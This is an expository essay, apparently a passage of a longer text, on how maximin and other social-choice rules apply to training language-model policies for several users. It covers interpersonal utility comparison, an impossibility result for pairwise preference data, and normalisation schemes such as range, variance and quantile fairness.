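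Any increasing function could replace cubing, provided we apply the same one to everybody, because it would keep the four scores in the same order and maximin uses only their order. The designer therefore needs a single ranking of positions, where a position is a person together with an outcome. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) uses the notation $(x,i)$ for the position of being person $i$ in state $x$.

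This joint ranking contains much more than each person's own preferences, because it also places one person's positions above or below another's. For $n$ people and $s$ outcomes without ties, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) counts $(s!)^n$ combinations of personal rankings and $(ns)!$ joint rankings. With two users and three responses, there are 36 combinations of personal rankings and 720 joint rankings, so each combination is compatible with 20 joint rankings.

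### Which changes of scale leave the choice alone

Sen describes what a designer knows by listing the changes to the utility numbers that must not affect the choice. If two sets of numbers carry the same usable information, a rule that relies only on that information must treat them alike. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) set out the main cases. In the table, $\varphi$ is an increasing function and every $b$ is positive.

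| Usable information | Changes that must not affect the choice | Rules it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | $\varphi_i(u_i)$, a separate function for each person | Neither maximin nor the sum |
| One ranking of all positions (level comparability) | $\varphi(u_i)$, the same function for everyone | Maximin and leximin |
| Each person's cardinal utility | $a_i+b_iu_i$ | Neither maximin nor the sum |
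| Cardinal utility with a common unit (unit comparability) | $a_i+b\,u_i$ | The sum |
| Cardinal utility with a common zero and unit | $a+b\,u_i$ | Maximin, leximin and the sum |

Cardinal utility helps here only if it can be compared between people in some way. Suppose the designer treats people alike, so that utilities of (1, 0) are as good as (0, 1). If nothing links the two scales, we can multiply user 1's utilities by 10, so (10, 0) must also be as good as (0, 1). Then (10, 0) is no better than (1, 0), even though user 1 gains and nobody loses. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove more generally that if the designer treats people alike and nothing links their scales, every list of utilities is as good as every other.

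Giving up equal treatment does not help. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem covers rules that respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options without regard to the others on offer. If such a rule uses only personal rankings, one person's preferences always decide the outcome. d'Aspremont and Gevers explain why replacing the rankings with cardinal utilities does not change this result. Two options give each person only one utility difference, and its size is meaningless without a second difference to compare it with.

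### From fairness between two people to maximin

Level comparability allows maximin, and with a few further conditions it leaves almost nothing else. The key condition is Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two options give everyone except persons $i$ and $j$ the same utility, and $i$ is worse off than $j$ under both. If

$$v_i<u_i<u_j<v_j,$$

then option $u$ is at least as good as option $v$. In other words, any gain to the worse-off person justifies any loss to the better-off one, as long as they don't change places.

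*A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) restates Hammond's 1976 theorem that leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity (names don't matter) and strong Pareto (an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody). Bosmans and Ooghe then show that maximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity, a weaker Pareto condition that applies only when everyone gains, and continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when utilities change slightly.

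The proof is short for two people. Take the utilities from the discussion of Harsanyi's objection, (0.40, 0.40) and (0.39, 0.99), and treat them as sure outcomes. To show that the equal outcome is better, we insert two others between them:

- (0.392, 1.00) is better than (0.39, 0.99), because both people gain.
- (0.394, 0.396) is at least as good as (0.392, 1.00), by Hammond equity. The worse-off person gains 0.002, the better-off person loses 0.604, and their order stays the same.
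- (0.40, 0.40) is better than (0.394, 0.396), because both people gain.

So (0.40, 0.40) beats (0.39, 0.99). The same steps work whenever one option has the higher minimum. If different people are worst off in the two options, anonymity lets us swap their names.

Continuity affects how a rule treats ties. Suppose we compare (0.40, 0.40) with (0.40, 0.99). The equal outcome ranks higher if we raise both its numbers by any amount, however small, and ranks lower if we reduce them by any amount. A continuous rule must therefore treat the two original outcomes as equally good, as maximin does. Leximin prefers (0.40, 0.99), so it is not continuous. Sakamoto (2020) uses a similar example in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* to show that no rule can satisfy Hammond equity, continuity and strong Pareto at once.

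Anonymity also matters in deriving maximin. Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization of the maximin social ordering*, derived it without anonymity, using only Hammond equity, continuity and weak Pareto. But Bosmans and Ooghe found a counterexample, a rule that compares two options only if the same person is worst off in both. Miyagishima's result still holds for rules that compare every pair of options.

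A designer who knows only utility levels has few alternatives to Hammond equity, even though it looks extreme. Suppose one move raises the worse-off person from 0.39 to 0.40 and lowers the better-off one from 0.99 to 0.41, while another raises the worse-off person from 0.01 to 0.60 and lowers the better-off one from 0.99 to 0.98. The four numbers come in the same order in both cases, so a single increasing function converts one case into the other, and the designer has to judge them alike. The designer must therefore favor the same person, either the worse-off or the better-off, in every such conflict. Treating them all as ties would violate strong Pareto, because slightly raising the worse-off person's gain would still leave a tie. d'Aspremont and Gevers combine this argument with the condition that people who are indifferent between the options should not affect the choice, and show that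 the only remaining rules are leximin and its mirror image, which always gives priority to the best off and which hardly anyone would defend.

In Harsanyi's example, maximin requires a doctor to give a drug to the patient who benefits least. This is a counterexample only if one patient's gain is larger than the other's. Sen points out that the objection needs more than level comparability, since without comparable differences we cannot call any gain small or any loss large. That is a weak defence of maximin, because the size of a gain may matter morally even if we can't measure it. D'Aspremont and Gevers were also unpersuaded that needing less information is a reason to choose leximin. They thought anyone able to compare people at all would naturally compare both levels and gains.

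Sen also gives a better defence, in an imaginary conversation about two states, x and y. Compared with x, y is better for one person, worse for the other, and more unequal. One speaker ranks the four positions but refuses to put numbers on the gaps ("I can't on weekdays, when I feel ordinal"), and recommends x. At weekends the same speaker assigns the two people 10 and 0 in y and 5 and 2 in x, and still recommends x although its total is lower. The speaker now knows the size of every gain and loss, and gives priority to the worse off as a moral judgement. Sakamoto's survey of the theorems is consistent with this. With a common zero and unit, Hammond equity still leads to leximin under the usual conditions, but a designer who rejects Hammond equity can choose the sum, or rules between the sum and leximin such as the generalised Gini functions.

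Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) proves that a rule that is equitable whenever only two people are in conflict must be equitable in the same sense for any number of people, if it compares utility levels and ignores options that are not on offer. Sen considered this extension to larger groups the least acceptable part of leximin. Bosmans and Ooghe illustrate why with four people whose utilities change from (10, 100, 1000, 1000) to (11, 11, 1000, 1000). Under Hammond equity the change is acceptable, but the second distribution is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures. Bosmans and Ooghe's theorem needs only a weaker condition, which applies when one person is worst off and everybody else is equally well off. Closing the gap then reduces inequality by any such measure. A defender of maximin can therefore do without the controversial cases,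 but still faces Harsanyi's objection.

### Policies are lotteries

All these theorems are about ranking lists of utilities from sure outcomes. But a policy gives each person a lottery over outcomes, and knowing how that person ranks the outcomes is not enough to determine which lottery is better, as with the two gambles earlier.

In the two-user example, responses a, b and c give utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and an even mix of a and b beats c by 0.5 to 0.4. Taking the square root of every utility leaves the zeros and ones unchanged and turns c into (0.632, 0.632). This preserves each user's ranking of the responses and every comparison between the users' utility levels from responses given for sure. But the even mix still gives each user 0.5, so c now beats it. Always giving c becomes the best policy, because the two expected utilities add up to $1+0.265\,\pi(c)$, which is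 highest when $\pi(c)=1$.

From the joint ranking of positions, the designer can infer only that c lies between 0 and 1, but the choice depends on whether c is above or below one half. To find that out, the designer must ask each user separately whether they would rather have c for certain or toss a coin between their best and worst responses. The same kind of question placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff on the traveller's scale, and comparisons between single responses cannot answer it, however many the designer collects.

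A single ranking of every user's position under every policy would be enough for maximin, because applying the same increasing function to all the expected utilities $U_i(\pi)$ never changes which is lowest. But that ranking includes each person's ranking of all policies, which are lotteries over responses, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem it already contains that person's cardinal utilities for responses.

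Comparing levels across policies also makes gains comparable. Suppose the designer finds that user 1 is exactly as well off under one policy as user 2 is under another. Two such matches, at different levels, fix the zero and the unit of one user's scale relative to the other's, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for two thermometers. The only changes of scale still allowed are those in the last row of the table. If no matches exist because user 1 is worse off than user 2 whatever happens, the designer can ignore user 2 but still needs user 1's cardinal utilities to choose between lotteries.

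So for policies, maximin needs no less information than the sum of utilities. Its defenders also can no longer reply that gains and losses have no size. If a designer can apply maximin to policies over which the users' levels overlap, they can also calculate that one user would lose 59 times as much as the other would gain, and they have to defend the choice on moral grounds.

### Many prompts and a penalty for drift

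Maximin would still require cardinal utilities even if an assistant always gave the same reply to the same prompt, because $U_i$ averages over prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better spelling or style on the other two. B wins on more prompts, but if the medical correction adds 100 to utility and each of the other improvements adds 0.2, A has a far higher average utility.

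Training makes such trade-offs whether or not the data show how to make them. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect. Suppose the reference policy gives a, b and c equal probability and $\tau=0.1$. The penalised maximin policy then selects c about 16 per cent of the time with the original utilities and about 65 per cent of the time with their square roots.

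Multiplying everyone's utilities by 10 does not change which policy has the highest minimum, but when the objective includes a penalty, it has the same effect as cutting $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1. In the earlier example, that cut more than tripled user 2's expected utility. The designer can avoid this dependence by limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model instead of penalising the movement. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as such a limit. The common unit then no longer matters, but the designer must still compare expected utilities among the permitted policies.

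### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum consider a person whose preferences over whole models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, with data that record only which of two responses to the same prompt the person prefers. They prove that no algorithm using only these data, however many comparisons there are, can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

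The proof uses two models that differ on just two prompts. Model 1 answers prompt $x_1$ better, and model 2 answers $x_2$ better. Suppose one developer values the improvement on $x_1$ at 3 and the improvement on $x_2$ at 1, and another values them at 1 and 3. They agree about which response is better at every prompt, so they produce identical data. Given that data and the same two models, an algorithm must make the same choice for both developers. But the first developer prefers model 1 and the second prefers model 2, so the algorithm is wrong for one of them.

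The two preferences in the proof also agree about every lottery over responses to the same prompt. A designer could therefore use such lotteries to learn each person's cardinal utilities at every prompt and still not know how much one prompt matters relative to another. Whitfill and Slocum show that a person's preferences over models determine the utilities $r(x,y)$ up to one positive factor shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. To put the prompts on this shared scale, the designer needs questions that compare across prompts, such as whether someone would rather have the better medical answer or the better-spelled one.

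The theorem assumes that people's choices always match their preferences, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people will almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the choice frequencies are nearly equal even though the dangerous advice matters more. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate how often people prefer one response to the other.

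An algorithm that uses only comparisons cannot always favour the model people prefer, but it may often do so. Whitfill and Slocum tested this with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough to ask annotators directly which model they preferred. The annotators also compared the individual responses and stated how much they would pay for each improvement. Over 401 cases, DPO using only the comparisons favoured the preferred model 83 per cent of the time, and a version using the stated amounts did so 90 per cent of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the first succeeded 33 per cent of the time and the second 92 per cent, with ties counted as successes for both. Comparisons alone therefore worked well in most of these small cases but poorly where the strength of preference changed the answer. The experiment cannot show how often strength of preference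 would change the answer for models that differ on thousands of prompts.

### What changes with several people

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single preference, which they take to be the developer's, and they set aside the problem of combining several people's preferences. The theorem still applies to maximin objectives, because if all users have the same utility function, the lowest expected utility is the one they share. An algorithm that could always find the maximin policy from comparisons would therefore also solve the one-person problem, which the theorem shows is impossible.

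With several people, a designer who doesn't know the strength of their preferences may also be unable to tell who is worst off. Suppose an assistant answers two prompts for two users. User 1 gets an excellent answer to one prompt, worth 1, and a useless answer to the other, worth 0. User 2 gets a middling answer to both, worth $m$ each time. The designer knows the full joint ranking of these positions, and so knows only that $m$ lies between 0 and 1. User 1's average is 0.5. If $m$ is 0.4, user 2 is worse off and the designer should improve user 2's answers, but if $m$ is 0.6, user 1 is worse off. For one person, the missing information leads to bad trade-offs between prompts, but here it can lead the designer to direct the whole training effort to the wrong person.

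Whitfill and Slocum's result leaves some constants undetermined, so the problem of the arbitrary zero returns, now at every prompt. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities at some prompt never changes which model that person prefers, but that person may no longer count as the worst off.

Maximizing the minimum utility requires data on everyone, even though the minimum is only one person's utility. The designer has to compare everyone's average utilities to find that person. The best policy also often leaves several people tied for last, as the even mix of a and b does, and the right balance between them depends on all their utilities.

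One version of the objective works with levels alone. The designer chooses the policy with the least bad worst case, taking the minimum over people, prompts and every response the policy might give. In the two-user example, this selects c both before and after taking square roots. This version has the drawbacks already described for such strict standards, above all that one prompt without a good answer can make every policy tie.

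### Choosing from a short list

A designer might object that real decisions are simpler than this. A company may have three finished assistants and need to release one to everybody. The three assistants are then the only options, and maximin needs only a joint ranking of every user's position under every assistant.

The objection is correct, but the information has to come from users who judge each assistant as a whole. A user who has worked with all three for a month and prefers one has already weighed good answers against bad ones and important questions against trivial ones. Comparisons of single responses do not contain that judgement, and it is expensive to collect. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models.

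The designer still has to compare utility levels between users. One way to avoid this is to use places in each person's ranking instead of levels. Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule*, study a voting rule that ranks each option by the lowest place any voter gives it. In their example with five voters and five options, the winner is an option that two voters put first, one second and two third. Each of the other options comes fourth or last for at least one voter.

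This rule treats third place as the same level of wellbeing for every voter, which can be badly wrong. It also ties the two assistants in the opening example, because the larger group prefers A and the smaller group prefers B, so each assistant is ranked second by one group. Yet the smaller group scores 2 under A, while nobody scores below 6 under B.

Adding a third assistant can break the tie in either direction. If it scores 8 with the larger group and 1 with the smaller, B comes last with the larger group, A never comes last, and A wins. If it scores 1 with the larger group and 3 with the smaller, A comes last with the smaller group and B wins. The rule is compatible with Arrow's theorem only because such additions can change the outcome, so whoever draws up the list of assistants can influence the result.

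A short list also leaves out policies that may serve the worst-off person better. For example, a list of a, b and c leaves out the even mix. If developers train the assistants on the list with the usual method, they maximise an expected reward over many prompts, so they have already made the trade-offs that require cardinal utilities.

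## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Suppose the designer has asked each user enough questions about lotteries to know their cardinal utilities exactly. In the two-user example, the maximin policy gives a and b half the time each. The designer could equally well have doubled user 2's utilities from a, b and c, from 0, 1 and 0.4 to 0, 2 and 0.8. If the policy gives a with probability $p$ and b otherwise, user 1 then gets $p$ and user 2 gets $2(1-p)$. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, so the maximin policy now gives a with probability $2/3$.

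Adding 0.3 to all of user 1's original utilities doesn't change any preference either. User 1 then gets $p+0.3$ and user 2 gets $1-p$, and the best mix gives $a$ only 35 per cent of the time.

Each change hurts the person whose numbers went up, because maximin treats them as better off and gives them less help. On the original scale, the doubling takes user 2 from 0.5 to 0.33, and the shift takes user 1 from 0.5 to 0.35. If the policy maximises the sum instead, the doubling helps user 2. Responses a and b originally tie with a total of 1 each, but after the doubling b totals 2, so the policy always gives b. The shift doesn't change which policy maximises the sum. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes the same pattern in the division of goods, where maximising the sum favours people with the most magnified utilities and maximising the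 minimum favours those with the most scaled-down ones. People who report their own utilities can therefore benefit from exaggerating what they stand to gain under a sum, or from claiming to be badly off under maximin.

### Comparing one mind with another

*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* attributes to Robbins, and to most economists since, the belief that every mind is totally inscrutable to others. Robbins was more moderate than many of his followers. Mises Wire points out that his 1938 comment does not dismiss interpersonal comparisons of utility as meaningless. In that comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist "very slender". He regarded the comparisons as value judgements that a government may need to make but economics can't verify. A designer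 who accepts this still has to choose a scale, because otherwise the scale will be whatever the estimation method happened to produce.

Harsanyi replied that people compare utilities all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place. To compare user 1 under response a with user 2 under response b, a judge considers whether it would be better to be user 1, with user 1's tastes and circumstances, and receive a, or to be user 2, with user 2's tastes and circumstances, and receive b. If the judge can also rank lotteries over such positions, those rankings give a single cardinal utility function over all the positions, which makes both levels and gains comparable. Harsanyi thought that well-informed judges would agree, because tastes have causes such as biology and upbringing, and anyone subject to the same causes would have the same tastes.

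That argument explains why user 1 likes a, but it doesn't settle whether it is better to be user 1 receiving a or user 2 receiving b. Two judges who know everything about both users could still disagree. Still, imagined exchange is at least an attempt to determine who is actually worse off, which maximin requires. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, argues for the more direct approach of measuring happiness itself, on a scale that is cardinal and comparable between people. He thinks modern economists are biased towards preferences and rankings.

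*Fair Utilitarianism* discusses a proposal to measure utility by counting just noticeable differences. The unit is the smallest improvement a person can detect, and it counts the same for everyone. But people differ in how finely they discriminate. A user who notices every small change in wording gains more units from the same improvement, which gives that user extra influence when utilities are summed and may make them look better off under maximin.

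### A common unit from preferences

Money is a more familiar outside measure. Suppose everyone's utility has the form $u_i = v_i + m_i$, where $m_i$ is the person's money and $v_i$ covers everything else. Then one more pound adds 1 to anyone's utility, so pounds provide a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) extends this idea to cases where nothing like money exists.

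They define a "virtual commodity" as a family of changes $\varphi_t$, where $\varphi_t(x)$ is outcome $x$ with $t$ units of the commodity added. Adding zero units changes nothing, and adding $t$ units and then $t'$ more is the same as adding $t+t'$ at once. The commodity can serve as a unit if everyone prefers more of it to less, and if adding the same amount to two options never changes which one a person prefers. People's utilities count as comparable if a single commodity works for all of them:

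$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t \quad\text{for every person } i.$$

Both conditions concern only how people rank options. If the options are policies, the rankings are of lotteries.

In the two-user example, such a commodity is probability moved from c and split equally between a and b. For each unit moved, each user gains 0.5 from a and b together and loses 0.4 from c, a net gain of 0.1. The net gain is the same for both users, so the utilities as originally written are already in a common unit.

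But an uneven split can also serve as a common unit. If 45 per cent of the probability goes to a and 55 per cent to b, user 1 gains 0.05 and user 2 gains 0.15, so both still prefer the change. To express utilities in this unit, we divide user 1's by 0.05 and user 2's by 0.15, which makes user 1's count three times as much relative to user 2's as before. A designer who maximises the sum would then always give a, but would always give b under the opposite split. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that several units may be available and that choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations.

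Sometimes no common unit exists. If c were not available, every change that helped one user would hurt the other, so no commodity could be good for both. The method therefore fails when two people's interests are directly opposed, which is when a designer most needs to compare their utilities.

Even utilities measured in money can lack a common unit in the sense just defined. Caradonna and Raines describe three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. The harm can be measured by the income each household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as satisfied as it is. Adding up those amounts favours the second tax, with a loss of 1.31 against 1.55 for the first. But the three households' amounts have no common unit. Their logarithms do, and adding those up favours the first tax, with a loss of 0.65 against 0.88 for the second.

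Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options without regard to the others and uses only comparisons in the common unit must maximise the sum of utilities. The result is much less helpful for maximin, because the unit fixes each person's utilities only up to an additive constant. We can know that two people gain equally from a change without knowing which of them started out worse off. We can therefore still add 0.3 to user 1's utilities, which moved the maximin policy from 50 to 35 per cent on a.

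The designer could choose the missing zero point for each person's utility, for example by counting everyone's utility under some reference policy as zero. Alternatively, the designer could minimise the largest regret, which requires no zero points. With either approach, a third option can affect the comparison of two others, which the theorem for sums rules out.

### Setting the scale by rule

A normalisation is a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each person's utility so that utilities can be compared between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes several purposes for such a rule. It might be meant to describe how people's utilities really compare. It might be a rule of fairness that stops someone with extremely strong preferences from dominating the decision, even if those preferences are real. Or it might help people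 reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about how their utilities compare.

The choice of scaling rule matters more for maximin than for a sum of utilities. A rule meant only to give people equal influence may assign the lowest number to someone who isn't the worst off in any ordinary sense, and maximin then gives that person priority.

$M_i$ and $m_i$ are the highest and lowest expected utilities that any policy can give person $i$, and $R_i$ is the expected utility the reference policy gives them. The table shows how often the best mix gives response a under each rule. Variance normalisation here gives every response equal weight. The two rows that use $R_i$ assume the reference policy from the earlier example, which gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. In the last column, the model can also give a fourth response, d, which is worth −1 to user 1 and 0 to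 user 2 and is not part of the best mix under any rule.

| Rule | Number compared | Original utilities | User 2's doubled | Response d added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | $U_i$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Range | $(U_i-m_i)/(M_i-m_i)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Variance | $(U_i-\text{mean}_i)/\text{sd}_i$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gain over reference | $U_i-R_i$ | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
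| Share of possible gain | $(U_i-R_i)/(M_i-R_i)$ | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Regret (minimise the largest) | $M_i-U_i$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

### Range

Range normalisation gives each person a utility of 0 for their worst policy and 1 for their best, so doubling or shifting someone's original utilities has no effect. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that this scaling has appeared often in the literature and drawn criticism almost as often. *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* defends it as an ethical standard for comparing strength of preference, without claiming it is the only possible one.

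Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, applies leximin to these utilities and derives the rule from five conditions. Three are standard: respect for unanimous preferences, equal treatment and separability. The fourth, Preference for Compromise, applies when people disagree about two options, a and b. If a third option is better for everyone than the one they like less, and no better for anyone than the one they like more, society should rank it at least as high as the worse of a and b. Response c is such a compromise at (0.4, 0.4) and would still be one at (0.01, 0.01), so this condition can be as demanding as Hammond equity. The fifth requires that new options leave the ranking of the old ones unchanged if they don't alter anyone's best or worst option. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for it and defends it mainly as convenient.

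When a new option does alter someone's best or worst outcome, the ranking can change. Adding d moves the best mix from one half to one third on a. User 1's worst outcome is now much worse, so b looks fairly good to user 1 by comparison, and the designer shifts probability towards user 2's favourite. If d were worth −9 to user 1, the best mix would choose a only one time in eleven. User 1 loses influence by strongly disliking a response that the assistant never gives, and would do better to hide that dislike. More generally, *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that unless one person dictates the outcome, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying or independent of irrelevant options.

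Sprumont thinks some of this sensitivity is desirable. Suppose one person prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and a new option appears that the first likes less than b and the second likes more than b. Option b has become a compromise and a has become an extreme, so it seems reasonable to start preferring b. He also limits the comparison to options that are feasible and ethically acceptable, and says that deciding which options qualify is a fundamental ethical question. The decision has a large effect for a language model, which could in principle produce threats, gibberish or instructions for self-harm. If these count as options, they set the bottom of everyone's scale.

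Range normalisation's other main fault is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one user depends on the assistant for medical advice and gets 60 per cent of their range, while another uses it for jokes and gets 50 per cent. The designer would then work on the jokes. The best argument for the rule, from Aziz, is that we may care what fraction of their own highest possible utility each person gets, rather than the absolute amount. He also proves a guarantee that holds however people's utilities really compare, provided each person's zero is set correctly. If a policy achieves 90 per cent of the best possible normalised minimum, no other policy can raise everyone's utility by more than about 11 per cent (a factor of 1/0.9).

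### Variance

Range normalisation uses only the two ends of a person's scale. Suppose one user sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable, with few distinctions within each class, while another finds nearly all replies much alike, apart from a few superb or dreadful ones. Range normalisation sets the first user's gap between acceptable and unacceptable replies equal to the second user's gap between superb and dreadful ones. The second user's preferences among ordinary replies then hardly count.

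*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes rescaling utilities so that their variance across options is the same for everyone. The aim is "equal say", meaning that no view gets extra influence just because of the scale it is written on. The paper also considers two alternatives based on average absolute differences, but equalizing variance is the only rule it can derive from reasonable assumptions under both of its definitions of equal say.

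This argument is about influence on a sum, where only the unit matters. Maximin also needs a zero, and the natural choice is each person's mean. In the table, adding d moves the mix to 0.45 under this rule. The change is smaller than under range normalisation because d is only one of four responses. This result depends on giving each response equal weight. Calculating the variance requires some weighting of the options, and the paper suggests using the decision-maker's prior probability of facing each one.

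For a language model, the reference policy's probabilities are an obvious weighting, since they give gibberish almost no weight. They also make the mean utility equal to $R_i$, so the designer compares gains over the reference policy. In the example, the best mix under this weighting gives $a$ 92.5 per cent of the time.

The designer must also decide whether to normalise within each prompt or across all of them. The paper calls these the narrow and broad versions and prefers the broad one. The narrow version needs much less information, but it can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, so correcting a spelling mistake would count as much for a user as correcting dangerous medical advice.

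*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a different measure of spread. It represents each stakeholder's utility as a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales each list so that the squared weights add up to 1, and averages the lists. It notes that one could instead scale the weights themselves to add up to 1. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares equally about both. The first stakeholder's weights are (1, 0) under either method. The second's are (0.5, 0.5) if the weights add up to 1 and (0.71, 0.71) if their squares do, which gives the second stakeholder about 41 per cent more influence.

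### Gains over the reference policy

Bargaining theory offers another way to set the zero point of each person's utility scale. It measures gains from the person's disagreement value, which is what they get if the parties fail to agree. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main rules for choosing an agreement. Ehud Kalai's egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain. The rule of Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

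If the designer uses the reference policy as the starting point, Kalai's rule helps user 2 very little because it preserves the original inequality. The reference policy gives the two users utilities of 0.92 and 0.07. The highest total any policy can reach is 1, so the two can gain only 0.01 between them, or 0.005 each. User 2 ends up with 0.075, compared with 0.5 under maximin without a baseline.

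The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises user 2 slightly further, to 0.079. It gives each user the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, which is 0.08 for user 1 and 0.93 for user 2, so user 2 gains more. But user 2's gain is limited because both rules leave user 1 no worse off than under the reference policy.

Kalai's rule needs a common unit because it compares the sizes of gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not, because doubling someone's utilities doubles both their gain and their largest possible gain. But its ranking depends on which other responses are available, as Stastny and colleagues note. If a new response raised someone's largest possible gain, their current gain would be a smaller share of it and they would get more priority. When each person's starting point is their worst outcome, the rule becomes range normalisation, and Sprumont credits Kalai and Smorodinsky with the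 first modern version of that approach.

A disagreement value makes sense for parties who can leave a negotiation. The reference policy is a weak substitute because it reflects the text a model learned from, and no user agreed to it. A better baseline might be what each person would do without the assistant, but the designer would then have to estimate the value of that alternative for everyone, including people who have no other source of help.

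### Regret

Minimising the largest regret reverses the effect of scale. When we double user 2's utilities, user 1's regret is still $1-p$, while user 2's becomes $2p$. These are equal at $p=1/3$, so the mix moves towards user 2's favourite, whereas ordinary maximin moved away from it. Because scaling up someone's utilities also scales up their regret, a person who exaggerates the strength of all their preferences gains influence, as they would if we maximised the sum of utilities.

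Adding d has no effect here, because it doesn't change the best either user could have had. Dividing each person's regret by their range removes the dependence on units, but the result is exactly 1 minus their range-normalised utility. Minimising the largest of these is therefore the same as maximin with range normalisation and has the same faults.

### Ranking a policy among all policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids putting utilities on a common scale. It measures a person's standing under a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than that one. Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change how they rank policies, so it doesn't change their standing. The designer still needs each person's own cardinal utilities.

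For a single prompt with three responses, the possible policies form a triangle with one response at each corner, and a share of policies is a share of the triangle's area. In the two-user example, each user likes the even mix of a and b at least as much as 58 per cent of all policies, and likes the policy of always giving c at least as much as 40 per cent of them. With many prompts or a changing environment, the triangle becomes a shape with many more dimensions, and a share of policies is a share of its volume.

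A policy is *q-quantile fair* if everyone's standing is at least $q$. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves

$$q=\Big(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell-1}\;\ge\;\frac1e\approx 0.37,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of combinations of situation and action, or of prompt and response for an assistant. The guarantee holds for any number of people and any preferences. It comes from a fact about convex shapes due to the mathematician Branko Grünbaum: a flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies they like no better than the central one lie on one side of such a cut. The central policy therefore meets the guarantee for everybody at once, although it takes no account of what anyone wants.

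The guarantee can't be improved in general. Suppose there are $\ell$ responses to one prompt and $\ell$ people, each of whom objects to a different response and is indifferent among the rest. Some response must have a probability of at least $1/\ell$, and the person who objects to it has a standing no higher than the guaranteed $q$. Alamdari and colleagues' proof instead gives each person a different favourite, but the guarantee isn't tight in that case, because an even mix of all responses gives everyone a standing of about 0.63 when $\ell$ is large.

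Many problems allow a $q$ far above the guarantee, so the paper also gives a method for finding the highest possible $q$. For a trial value of $q$, the method calculates how much utility each person needs to reach that standing. It then uses a linear programme to check whether any policy gives everyone enough, and raises or lowers $q$ accordingly.

The experiments simulate the monitoring of five warehouses. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, and the policy can inspect at most one at a time. People care about different warehouses, and their penalties for incidents vary in size by a random factor. The researchers estimated standings from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten simulated cases. They compared several rules by inequality (the Gini index, where lower is more equal) and by the geometric mean of people's outcomes.

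| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Geometric mean | Gini, 10 people with random sets | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Highest total standing | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest minimum standing | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Leximin did badly because it used the raw returns. Because these returns are negative penalties, a person with a large random factor looked worse off and got more help. The comparison clearly shows that an unnormalised minimum is unreliable when people's scales differ. It doesn't show that standings are better than other normalisations, because the researchers measured inequality on range-normalised returns but didn't test maximin on them.

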